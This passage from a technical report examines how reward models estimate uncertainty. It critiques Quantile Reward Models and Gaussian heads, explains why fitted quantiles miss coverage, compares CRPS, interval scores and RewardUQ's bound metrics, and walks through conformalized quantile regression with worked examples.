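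Sorting the predictions is the simplest repair, and it always helps the loss. If the prediction at the lower level $\tau_1$ is $a$ and the prediction at the higher level $\tau_2$ is a smaller number $b$, swapping them reduces the total pinball loss by exactly

$$(\tau_2 - \tau_1)(a - b),$$

whatever the label turns out to be. In the example at $x = 6$ the reduction is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$.

The other common repair makes crossing impossible from the start. The network outputs the lowest quantile and then a series of positive steps:

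$$\hat q_{k+1}(x) = \hat q_k(x) + \log\big(1 + e^{a_k(x)}\big).$$

The logarithm is positive for any $a_k(x)$, so the quantiles always increase. But an error in one step shifts every quantile above it. The steps are also never exactly zero, although true quantiles on a whole-number scale are often tied.

Both repairs put the quantiles in order, but an ordered interval can still be badly wrong. At $x = 5$ in the example, sorting changes nothing and the interval has zero width, so a response outside the range of the training data gets the most confident interval possible. Pan and colleagues assume ordered quantiles when they build their intervals, so a developer who adopts their method should check that the outputs are in order.

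### Quantile Reward Models

Dorka applied linear quantile heads to reward modelling in 2024 and called the method Quantile Reward Models (QRM). The heads use frozen embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model.

In the first stage, Dorka fits quantiles for 19 attributes from eight datasets. The attributes include helpfulness, truthfulness, code style and safety. Each has its own set of at most 60,000 labels, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and 19 heads, one for each quantile level from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. This makes 361 heads in total. An L1 penalty, which pushes small weights to zero, limits overfitting.

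In the second stage, a gating network takes the embedding of the prompt alone and assigns the attributes weights that sum to 1. For a question about code, it might give most weight to the code attributes. Dorka trains this network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the mean of the combined distribution as the score.

The safety attribute is an awkward fit for this method because its label is binary, coded 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. If 12% of raters would call a response unsafe, the true quantile is 0 at every level up to 0.12 and 1 at every level above it, so all nineteen quantiles together represent a single probability.

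QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. ArmoRM, which uses the same design but predicts one number per attribute instead of 19 quantiles, scored 90.8. QRM scored higher on chat, hard chat and reasoning, and lower on safety (91.1 against 92.2). Dorka suspects that QRM did better overall because it handles conflicting annotations better. The 0.4-point gap is too small to support much of an explanation, since it would be about 12 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs if each counted equally.

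The larger problem is that RewardBench tests only ranking, so doubling the width of every predicted distribution around its mean would leave the score at 91.2. Dorka reports no test of coverage or calibration, so the paper offers no evidence that QRM's 5% and 95% quantiles enclose 90% of the labels. Dorka also did not train on raw conflicting ratings of the same response, leaving that to future work.

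### Averaging quantiles is different from mixing distributions

QRM combines the attributes with the formula

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(\tau) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m\, Q_m(\tau),$$

where $Q_m(\tau)$ is the quantile of attribute $m$ and $g_m$ its weight. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but a mixture averages probabilities:

$$F_{\text{mix}}(y) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m\, F_m(y).$$

The two can differ completely. Suppose one attribute always scores 0 and another always scores 10, with equal weights. The mixture puts half its probability on 0 and half on 10. The averaged quantiles are 5 at every level, so QRM's formula puts all the probability on 5, a value neither attribute takes. A response that is extremely helpful and extremely harmful would look like one of certain, middling quality. Dorka presents distinct modes in the reward distribution as a way to represent conflicting preferences, but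 averaging can erase them.

RewardBench could not have shown this, because it and the gating network use only the mean, which is the same for both methods (5 in the example).

The right formula depends on the label. If the label is the weighted average of the attribute ratings, it is always 5 in this example, and a mixture would be wrong. But the spread of a weighted average generally depends on how the attributes vary together, and QRM's formula is exact only if they rise and fall exactly together. For two equally weighted attributes, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, QRM's formula gives a 90% interval 3.3 points wide. The correct width is 2.3 points if the attributes are independent, and zero if one always falls by as much as the other rises.

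A developer who wants an interval for a weighted average should compute that average for each response in the training data and fit the quantiles to those averages directly. This is possible with HelpSteer, where every response is rated on five attributes. It is impossible for QRM's full set of 19 attributes because the labels come from separate datasets, which also means nobody can test the coverage of QRM's combined interval.

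### Gaussian heads

The main alternative from the same period predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each attribute and assumes a normal distribution. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Model*, trained such a model on HelpSteer 2, starting from an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, and compared two losses. One is the negative log-likelihood,

$$\log s + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2},$$

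which does teach the model a spread. If $s$ is too small, large errors become very expensive, and if it is too large, the first term grows. The other draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimises its squared distance from the label. With $\varepsilon$ for a standard normal draw, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + s\varepsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + s^2 .$$

This is lowest at $s = 0$ no matter how much the raters disagree. Lou and colleagues derive the effect and report that the spread fell to around 0.01 in practice.

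The model trained on sampled scores still ranked responses better. It scored 92.9 on RewardBench, against 92.5 for the reward model it started from, while the likelihood-trained version did not beat that starting model. But the standard deviation of the model trained on sampled scores gives intervals of almost no width, so Lou and colleagues used the likelihood-trained version for their uncertainty experiments. The 92.9 is also little evidence of how Gaussian heads compare with quantiles, because QRM started from a weaker reward model.

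The Bradley-Terry loss cannot train these heads to predict a spread. It is a convex function of the difference between two scores, so adding random noise to the scores can only raise the average loss, and training shrinks the spread towards zero. Lou and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they wrongly argue that the gradient for the spread is exactly zero. The model by Siththaranjan and colleagues avoids this shrinkage by averaging over the noise before taking the logarithm.

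A Gaussian head needs two numbers instead of 19, its quantiles never cross, and it can estimate extreme quantiles from few labels because the assumed curve supplies the tails. Its disadvantage is that the ratings may not follow that curve. If 85% of raters give a response 4 out of 4 and 15% give it 0, the mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 1.43. The true 5% and 95% quantiles are 0 and 4, but the Gaussian 90% interval runs from 1.05 to 5.75. It extends well beyond the top of the scale and excludes every zero, which is a serious defect in a safety score.

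Lou and colleagues tested whether the predicted variance rises on unfamiliar inputs by comparing ordinary HelpSteer 2 examples with multiplication problems such as 233 × 6124. The variance was much larger for the multiplication problems, but the researchers list only three, which is weak evidence that the same would happen on other unfamiliar text. They also found that preference accuracy rose when they discarded the responses with the largest variance, but they did not measure coverage in either test.

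### Later quantile reward models

The closest successor to QRM is the 2026 reward model by Pan and colleagues. It adds a small neural network to a language model, predicts many quantiles together and uses the median as the reward. Pan and colleagues sort the test responses by interval width and measure the error of the median on the half with the narrower intervals. On HelpSteer the mean squared error in that half was 0.387, compared with 0.432 for standard conformalized quantile regression and 0.611 for a random half of a baseline model's predictions. The widths therefore help distinguish responses that are easy to score from hard ones. But this result cannot show whether the intervals reach 90% coverage, because multiplying every width by ten would leave the order of the responses and the error unchanged.

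On coarse scales, using the median as the reward can give the same score to responses with very different ratings. If 60% of raters give a response a 3, its median is 3 whether the other 40% give it a 4 or a 0. The means in these two cases are 3.4 and 1.8, so QRM, which uses the mean, distinguishes them.

*MTRec* (2025) applies quantile regression to recommender systems, inferring a distribution of each user's rewards from recorded behaviour, without ratings. This avoids the cost of labels but leaves no observed rewards to check the quantiles against.

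### Why fitted quantiles miss their stated coverage

A model that minimises the pinball loss has roughly the right share of training labels below each quantile. This may not hold for new labels, where the errors tend to go in one direction.

Suppose the labels are standard normal for every input, so the true 90% quantile is 1.28. A fitted model predicts 0.78 for half of the inputs and 1.78 for the other half. Its errors average to zero, but its coverage is 78% on the first half and 96% on the second, or 87% overall. Labels become rarer as values rise near an upper quantile, so a prediction 0.5 too low excludes more labels than a prediction 0.5 too high adds. Random estimation error therefore reduces coverage even when it is unbiased.

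Bai and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for linear quantile regression with normally distributed features. With $d$ features and $n$ training examples, and $d/n$ small, the coverage of a quantile at level $\tau > 0.5$ is approximately

$$\tau - \left(\tau - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{d}{n}.$$

With ten examples per feature, a fitted 90% quantile covers about 86% of new labels, even when the model has the correct form and there are more data than parameters. As $d/n$ grows, coverage falls further and this approximation becomes less accurate. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues with 300 examples and 90 features, more than 20% of labels fell above the 90% quantile, instead of the intended 10%.

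Embeddings have enough features for this to matter. A Llama-3 8B embedding has 4,096 features, and QRM's HelpSteer attributes have about 35,000 labels each, so $d/n$ is about 0.12. At that ratio, the formula gives 90% coverage for the 95% quantile and, if the lower end behaves symmetrically, roughly 79% for a nominal 90% interval. QRM's L1 penalty removes many features and should reduce the shortfall, but measuring the reduction would require a coverage test.

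In the extreme case, a model has enough parameters to pass through every training label. Its pinball loss on the training data is then zero at every quantile level, so the 5% and 95% quantiles can coincide, leaving an interval of zero width. Bai and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with symmetric noise, such a fit has coverage close to 50%, whichever level the developer asked for. Stopping training early, as Pan and colleagues do, is partly a defence against this.

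A shortage of labels affects estimates of extreme quantiles most. Among 1,000 ratings of medical responses, about ten lie above the true 99% quantile, and the fit at that level depends almost entirely on those ten. For normally distributed labels, the standard error of an estimated 99% quantile is about three times that of the median. An 80% or 90% interval is therefore much easier to estimate than a 98% interval.

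At levels 0 and 1, the pinball loss has no unique minimiser. For $\tau = 1$, it does not penalise predictions that are too high, so any value above all the labels gives a loss of zero, whether it is 5 or 5,000. Pan and colleagues use evenly spaced levels that include both 0 and 1, so the loss does not determine their outermost quantiles. On a bounded scale, these can simply be set to the ends of the scale. QRM avoids the problem by using 0.05 and 0.95 as its lowest and highest levels.

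A developer can compensate for under-coverage by training at a more extreme level. With ten examples per feature, the formula above gives a training level of 94.4% for 90% coverage. Gibbs and colleagues choose the level from the data. They compute the model's coverage on each training example when that example is left out of the fit, and adjust the level until the average matches the target. Their method for doing this takes about as much computation as a single fit. In their simulations, changing the level was enough up to about one feature per ten examples. Beyond that, even levels close to 100% left too many labels uncovered, and the method also needed a penalty on the weights. Its theoretical guarantee is only asymptotic, whereas conformal correction can guarantee marginal coverage for a finite sample.

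## Scoring the predicted distribution with CRPS and coverage tests

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a reward model's whole predicted distribution with the observed label. This makes it more informative than ranking accuracy, which cannot show whether the predicted spread is right.

### Three formulas for CRPS

Let $F(z)$ be the predicted probability that the label is at most $z$. For a label $y$, the perfect forecast would be a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at $y$. CRPS integrates the squared gap between the forecast and this step:

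$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz .$$

Suppose a model gives the ratings 1, 2 and 3 equal probability and the label is 3. Between 1 and 2, $F$ is 1/3 and the step is 0, so the squared difference contributes 1/9. Between 2 and 3, $F$ is 2/3 and the step is still 0, which contributes 4/9. $F$ and the step are equal everywhere else, so the CRPS is 5/9, or about 0.556.

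The second formula suits models that produce samples. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| .$$

In the example, the distances from the label are 2, 1 and 0, so the first term is 1. The average distance over the nine possible pairs of draws is 8/9, and subtracting half of that from the first term gives $1 - 4/9$, which is again 0.556. When the forecast is a single number, the score becomes the absolute error (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). CRPS therefore has the same unit as the label, and a developer can use it to compare a quantile model with an ordinary reward model trained on the same ratings.

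The third formula is twice the pinball loss, integrated over all quantile levels:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(y - F^{-1}(\tau)\big)\, d\tau .$$

The predicted quantile in the example is 1 for the lowest third of the levels, 2 for the middle third and 3 for the rest. The integral is $1/9 + 1/6 + 0 = 5/18$, and doubling it gives 5/9. For a model with a fixed set of quantiles, twice the average pinball loss approximates the CRPS. QRM's levels run only from 0.05 to 0.95, so this average would leave out the outer tails.

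Gneiting and Raftery define the CRPS with a minus sign, so higher is better. Most later work drops the sign, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). This report also drops it, so lower is better.

### Why the true distribution gets the best score

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. For CRPS, this follows from a short calculation. Let $G$ be the true distribution of labels for some input. At a threshold $z$, the step equals 1 with probability $G(z)$, so the expected squared gap is $(F-G)^2 + G(1-G)$. Integrating over all thresholds gives

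$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\big[\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)\big] = \int (F-G)^2\,dz + \int G(1-G)\,dz .$$

The second integral does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when $F = G$. CRPS is therefore strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

Some plausible scores fail this test. For example, Gneiting and Raftery show that the expected squared distance between a random draw from the forecast and the label is improper, because the best forecast is a single point at the mean. Lou and colleagues' loss for sampled scores has the same flaw.

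The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the label, is strictly proper but becomes misleading when a model predicts a smooth density for whole-number ratings. The model can lower its score without limit by putting an ever narrower spike on each whole number, even though this doesn't improve the forecast. *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression* (Kelen, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem on a wine dataset whose labels take only six values. A Bayesian network that predicts a mixture of normal curves scored −5.11, compared with 0.80 for networks trained on CRPS, yet its typical prediction error was slightly larger (0.66 against 0.63). CRPS uses cumulative probabilities, so narrowing the spikes can't lower it without limit.

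### A lower CRPS with worse coverage

CRPS is a proper score, so the true distribution has the best expected score, but the scores of two wrong forecasts don't show which is better calibrated. Suppose mean ratings are normally distributed across responses, and the labels for each response are normally distributed around its mean, both with a standard deviation of 1. An overconfident model predicts every response's mean exactly but halves the standard deviation of its labels. A constant model predicts the overall distribution of labels for every response, with a standard deviation of 1.41.

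| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Coverage of the 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.564 | 90% | 3.29 |
| Overconfident model | 0.610 | 59% | 1.64 |
| Constant model | 0.798 | 90% | 4.65 |

A developer who chose by CRPS alone would pick the overconfident model, whose 90% intervals miss 41% of the labels. CRPS is also not very sensitive to spread. Halving the standard deviation raises the score by only 8%, while coverage falls by 31 percentage points.

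Splitting the average score into three parts shows where the difference comes from. Group together the responses that receive the same forecast $F_k$, and let $w_k$ be the group's share of all responses, $G_k$ the distribution of its labels and $\bar G$ the distribution of all labels. Then

$$\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k \int (F_k - G_k)^2 dz}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k \int (G_k - \bar G)^2 dz}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\int \bar G(1-\bar G)\,dz}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

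Reliability measures miscalibration, so zero is best. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate responses with different labels. Uncertainty depends only on the labels, so in the example it is 0.798 for both models. The constant model has zero reliability error and zero resolution. The overconfident model has a reliability error of 0.046, but its resolution of 0.234 is larger, so its overall score is better.

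The decomposition is hard to estimate for reward models because two responses rarely receive exactly the same forecast. If every response forms its own group and has one label, $G_k$ is the step function at that label. The reliability term then equals the entire CRPS, even for a perfect model. A developer has to pool responses with similar forecasts, and the result depends on how they group them.

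Dividing the CRPS by the uncertainty term and subtracting the result from 1 gives a skill score, which is 0.24 for the overconfident model and 0 for the constant one. Skill scores make results on different rating scales look comparable, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. They also caution against comparing scores between datasets, because some labels are easier to predict than others.

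Score differences between models on the same data need a significance check. In *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026), one method had the lowest average CRPS on all three test datasets, but the methods' scores on individual examples overlapped heavily. The natural check is to compute the difference between two models' scores on each response, then the standard error of the average difference. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average gap of 0.01 needs about 3,600 independent labels to reach two standard errors.

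### Rare, very bad responses

CRPS gives little weight to unlikely outcomes because it squares the gap in probability. Suppose that 98% of labels for some kind of response are 8 and 2% are 0, perhaps because a few raters notice a dangerous error. A model that puts all its probability on 8 misses those raters, but its expected CRPS exceeds the best possible value by only $0.02^2 \times 8 = 0.0032$. A second model correctly puts 2% on 0 but places the other 98% at 8.1. Its excess is thirty times as large, at 0.096, even though it is the better model for a safety decision.

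Threshold-weighted CRPS addresses this by multiplying the squared gap by a weight that depends on the threshold:

$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz, \qquad w(z) \ge 0 .$$

If the weight is 1 below 3 and 0 above, the first model's excess is 0.0012 and the second model's is zero, so the ranking reverses. The weighted score is still proper, but this version excludes errors above 3, so it should supplement the ordinary CRPS. The penalty for missing the 2% is still small, and 400 labels would contain only about eight such ratings.

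Scoring only the responses whose labels turned out to be below 3 is improper. A model could improve its score by predicting a low label for every response, since the responses for which this was wrong would drop out of the test.

A model can also do well on CRPS when its errors are all in the same direction. If a forecast is symmetric around 5, labels of 4 and 6 get the same score, so the average is the same whether half the labels are 4 and half are 6 or all of them are 6. Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, gives the example of a forecaster who assigns heads a probability of one half and gets the same total score for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails.

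### Coverage and its sampling error

The most direct check on a 90% interval is to count how many new labels fall inside it. With $n$ independent labels, the standard error of the count, as a share, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}},$$

which is 1.5 percentage points for 400 labels. Two standard errors are 3 points, so a measured coverage of 88% is consistent with a claim of 90%, while 85% is not. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 3,500 labels.

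Labels are often not independent. If 400 ratings come from 80 responses with five ratings each, one badly placed interval can miss all five. With a correlation of 0.5 between misses on the same response, the margin of error grows from 3 points to about 5. Resampling whole responses, or whole prompts if each prompt has several responses, gives a more accurate error estimate than the formula does.

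An interval from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile should leave 5% of labels below it and 5% above. If 9% fall below and 1% above, total coverage is still 90%, but the model overrates responses almost twice as often as it should. The lower tail matters more for a reward that a policy will maximise. With 400 labels, the margin of error for a 5% tail is about 2 percentage points. Some intervals do not aim for equal tails. Pan and colleagues use the shortest run of neighbouring quantiles, so the lower end might be the 2% quantile for one response and the 8% quantile for another. A test then has to compare the share of labels below the interval with the average of the lower quantile levels that the method chose.

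Measuring coverage within groups shows whether coverage that is too high in some groups is offsetting coverage that is too low in others. Useful groupings include prompt type, language, predicted score and interval width. A group of 40 labels has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is too wide to be of much use. If a developer tests ten groups separately at the 95% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to fail even when all ten are fine, so it is best to choose a few large groups in advance. The groups must not depend on the label itself, because even a perfect model's intervals will miss an unusually large share of the lowest labels.

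### The probability integral transform

A coverage test checks one interval, whereas the probability integral transform checks all quantile levels together. For each label $y$, the transform computes $u = F(y)$, the predicted probability of a label no higher than $y$. If the forecasts are right and the labels are continuous, these values are uniform between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat apart from random variation.

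A U-shaped histogram means the predicted distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. A histogram that slopes down from left to right means the labels tend to be lower than predicted. For the overconfident model above, each outermost twentieth of the histogram would contain about 20% of the labels instead of 5%. With 400 labels, ten bins are probably enough, since each should contain 40 labels, give or take 12.

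On a whole-number scale, $u$ can take only a few values, so even a perfect model produces an uneven histogram. The standard fix is to draw $u$ at random within the jump in the predicted cumulative distribution at the observed label. If a model gives the ratings 0 to 4 probabilities of 2%, 8%, 25%, 45% and 20%, and the label is 3, then $u$ is drawn at random between 0.35 and 0.80.

A flat histogram does not show that the forecasts are informative, because the constant model would also produce one while giving every response the same distribution. Opposite errors in two groups can cancel out in the overall histogram, so it is worth drawing a separate one for each large group too.

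### The interval score

Gneiting and Raftery propose the interval score for evaluating width and coverage together. For an interval $[l, u]$ with a miscoverage rate $\alpha$,

$$S_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval, multiplied by $2/\alpha$. For a 90% interval ($\alpha = 0.1$), each point by which the label falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 points of width. The interval $[3, 8]$ scores 5 if the label is 5 and 25 if the label is 2, while $[0, 10]$ scores 10 in both cases.

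The interval score ranks the two models in the example in the opposite order from CRPS. Its expected value is 6.27 for the overconfident model and 5.83 for the constant one, compared with 4.13 for the true distribution. The overconfident model does better on CRPS because CRPS averages over all levels, including the central ones, where predicting the right mean helps most. If the decision depends on a 90% interval, the interval score at that level is more relevant than CRPS.

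The score still does not replace a coverage test. An overconfident model whose intervals extend one standard deviation on each side of the correct mean would score 5.33, which is better than the constant model, even though its intervals would cover only 68% of outcomes.

### Training a network on CRPS

A strictly proper score can also serve as a training loss. Quantile networks that minimise the average pinball loss over many levels already do this approximately. *DistPred* (2024) instead trains a network to generate many samples in a single pass, using a proper scoring rule as the loss.

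Kelen and colleagues feed random noise into the network instead. The first layers process the input once. The later layers run many times, each time with fresh noise from a standard normal distribution, and each run outputs one possible label. With draws $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|y-x_i| \;-\; \frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j| .$$

The first term pulls the draws towards the label, and the second pushes them apart. Each input needs only one label, and the predicted distribution is not restricted to a particular shape. Sorting the draws first makes the double sum faster to compute.

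The factor $n(n-1)$ corrects a bias, because using $n^2$ would count each draw's zero distance from itself and so understate the spread. In the earlier example, 0.556 is correct if 1, 2 and 3 are the entire forecast, but if they are three draws from a larger distribution, the corrected estimate is $1 - 2/3 = 0.333$. The correction also matters in evaluation, because the uncorrected formula penalises a model with fewer draws. Training on the biased loss should make a model overconfident, although Kelen and colleagues write that the bias makes it underconfident. The biased loss rewards spread too little, and with a single draw it is just the absolute error, which pushes the forecast towards a point at the median.

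A second version attaches a weight to every draw, so the network can represent an unlikely region without generating draws there in exact proportion to its probability. These sample weights are separate from the threshold weights above.

Kelen and colleagues tested the method on nine standard regression datasets with between 308 and 45,730 examples. The best version overall pooled weighted draws from five separately trained networks, which allows for some epistemic uncertainty. It had the best logarithmic score on five of the datasets, though for methods that only produce samples, this comparison depends on an estimated density. Its root mean squared error was lowest or tied for lowest on all but one dataset, where it was 0.78 against 0.77.

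Calibration plots, a cumulative form of the probability integral transform histogram, looked good on seven datasets. On the other two, the predicted distributions were too wide, even on the training data, so Kelen and colleagues suspect a training problem such as too high a learning rate.

A single network took 2.1 times as long to train as one that predicts a mixture of normal curves, and the group of five took about 7 times as long. The number of draws mattered mainly on the larger datasets. On the largest, using 100 draws instead of 2 improved the logarithmic score from 2.66 to 2.22, but on one of the smallest, 2 draws did slightly better than 100.

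None of the datasets contains language-model embeddings, so these results are only indirect evidence for reward models. CRPS penalises errors in the spread only weakly, so a network trained on it needs the same coverage tests as any other model.

### When the only data are comparisons

CRPS and coverage need a label on an observable scale, which a dataset of comparisons lacks. *RewardUQ* instead tests bounds on the probability that one response beats another. A reward model predicts a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$ for each response, which gives a lower bound $\underline r = r - \beta u$ and an upper bound $\overline r = r + \beta u$ for some factor $\beta$. The bounds on the preference probability are

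$$\overline p(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\overline r(y) - \underline r(y')\big), \qquad \underline p(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\underline r(y) - \overline r(y')\big).$$

If two responses have rewards of $2 \pm 0.5$ and $1 \pm 0.5$, the predicted probability that the first wins is 73%, with bounds of 50% and 88%.

The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) checks these bounds against the raters' choices. It sorts the comparisons into bins $B_m$ by their upper bound and compares the average bound $\overline p(B_m)$ with the observed win rate $P(B_m)$:

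$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(P(B_m) - \overline p(B_m),\, 0\big).$$

A bin with an average upper bound of 80% and a win rate of 84% adds 0.04 times its share of the data to the error, but it would add nothing if its win rate were 70%. The test includes every pair in both orders, so the error for the lower bounds is the same.

Because the penalty is one-sided, very wide bounds get a perfect score. If $u$ is huge, every upper bound is close to 1, so no win rate can exceed it and the EBCE is zero. Zero-width bounds can also score well, because their EBCE is exactly half the ordinary expected calibration error, which is small when the predicted probabilities are well calibrated.

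*RewardUQ* therefore adds a ranking score, which calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ the numbers of confident ones among them. With a trade-off parameter $a$, which the paper sets to 0.2,

$$RS_a = \frac{CT}{T + aF} - \frac{CF}{F + aT}.$$

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, 400 of them confidently, and makes 20 confident errors. Its ranking score is 0.42. Infinitely wide intervals would score 0 because they always overlap. Zero-width intervals, which make every prediction confident, would score 0.40. The ranking score therefore penalises uselessly wide intervals, but this model scores only 0.02 higher than it would with zero-width intervals, despite making 180 fewer confident errors.

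*RewardUQ* compares four methods:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | Spread of the rewards from 20 networks on the same embedding | The small networks |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | Spread of the rewards from 8 adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's layers | The adapters and their linear heads |
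| Dropout with direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Spread over 20 random maskings of a language model trained directly on comparisons, whose probabilities imply a reward | The language model |
| Bayesian linear head | Formula based on the embeddings in the training comparisons | One linear head |

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so ensemble members can differ by a constant, which can be mistaken for uncertainty. To limit this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps rewards close to zero. The Bayesian head computes $u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $z$ is the response's embedding and $H$ summarises the differences between embeddings in the training pairs. This uncertainty estimate grows in directions that few training pairs covered, a property that fitted quantiles lack.

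The experiments used three training datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested the models on RewardBench. The language models were generic Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Because of cost, the experiments used the adapter and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

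Model size and initialisation mattered most, and no method was best in every setting. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of small networks when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Both methods rely on fixed embeddings and improved considerably when they started from a Skywork model. With generic Qwen3 embeddings, they did worse than the two methods that adapt the language model itself. Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

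The EBCE was below 0.01 for the two Qwen3 models that *RewardUQ* examines most closely. It was typically below 0.04 across all settings, but rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the generic 32-billion-parameter model. Wide bounds easily achieve a low EBCE, so these figures are weak evidence that the bounds are useful. They also concern average win rates within bins, so they do not show how often an interval would contain a person's rating. *RewardUQ* did not test the bounds during reinforcement learning.

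## Turning fitted quantiles into intervals with a coverage guarantee

Intervals between fitted quantiles often cover fewer labels than their levels imply. A developer can measure the shortfall on held-out labels, then widen the intervals to correct it. Romano and colleagues' conformalized quantile regression (CQR) does this and guarantees marginal coverage at any sample size, as long as the new response is exchangeable with the held-out responses.

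### The procedure

1. Split the labelled responses at random into a fitting set and a calibration set of $n$ responses.
2. Fit a lower and an upper quantile, such as 5% and 95%, on the fitting set alone.
3. For each calibration response, compute how far the label falls outside the fitted interval:
$$E_i = \max\{\hat q_{\text{lo}}(X_i) - Y_i,\; Y_i - \hat q_{\text{hi}}(X_i)\}.$$
4. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. Call it $Q$.
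5. For a new response, output $[\hat q_{\text{lo}}(X) - Q,\; \hat q_{\text{hi}}(X) + Q]$.

If the fitted interval is $[1.5, 3.0]$ and the label is 4, the score is 1.0. If the label is 2, the score is $-0.5$, because the label is inside the interval, 0.5 from the nearer end.

With 19 calibration responses and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. If the 18th smallest score is 0.4, every new interval grows by 0.4 at each end, so a fitted interval of $[2.1, 3.6]$ becomes $[1.7, 4.0]$.

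When $Q$ is negative, the fitted intervals were too wide and CQR narrows them. A very short interval may then become empty, but the guarantee still holds because it counts empty intervals as misses. With fewer than nine calibration responses, $k$ exceeds $n$ at 90% coverage, and the only valid interval is the whole scale. Clipping intervals to the rating scale never reduces coverage, since no label lies outside it.

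### Why the guarantee holds

Let $E_{n+1}$ be the score of the new response, computed with its unknown label. The label falls inside the widened interval exactly when $E_{n+1} \le Q$.

Now rank all $n+1$ scores together and assume there are no ties. The new score is at most $Q$ exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration scores are smaller than it, which means that its rank among the $n+1$ is $k$ or lower. Because the responses are exchangeable and the fitted quantiles did not depend on any of them, every rank from 1 to $n+1$ is equally likely for the new score. Therefore

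$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

In the example, the coverage is $18/20$, exactly 90%. Rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$, so with 1,000 calibration responses the coverage is at most 90.1% if there are no ties, and ties can only raise it.

The proof also shows why the formula uses $n+1$. With 20 calibration scores, the ordinary 90% quantile is the 18th smallest, which would give coverage of only $18/21$, or 85.7%.

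The coverage guarantee holds even if the fitted quantiles are poor, provided the calibration labels had no influence on them. A model fits its training labels more closely than new ones, so scores computed on the fitting set would be too small and $Q$ would be too low. Choosing a checkpoint or a penalty by its results on the calibration set causes a milder form of the same problem. *Full* conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the model with every candidate value of the new label, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes. This uses the data more efficiently, but refitting a large model that often is rarely practical.

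The exact quantiles of whole-number ratings often cover far more than the nominal share. Fitted quantiles, however, are usually decimals that differ slightly between responses, so the conformity scores have few ties, and CQR brings average coverage back towards 90% by cutting off ratings at the edge of some intervals. Two nearly identical responses may get lower ends of 0.99 and 1.01, in which case only the first interval contains a rating of 1. Rounding the ends outwards to whole numbers removes this arbitrariness and preserves the guarantee, but causes some over-coverage.

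### What calibration changes in practice

Romano and colleagues compared methods on eleven standard regression datasets, with 20 random splits of each and a coverage target of 90%. They divided each dataset's labels by their mean absolute value, so interval lengths are multiples of that mean.

| Method | Average length | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, constant-width conformal interval | 2.16 | 89.92% |
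| Neural network, width scaled by predicted error | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 1.49 | 88.51% |
| Quantile network with CQR | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 2.23 | 92.62% |
| Quantile forest with CQR | 1.41 | 90.33% |

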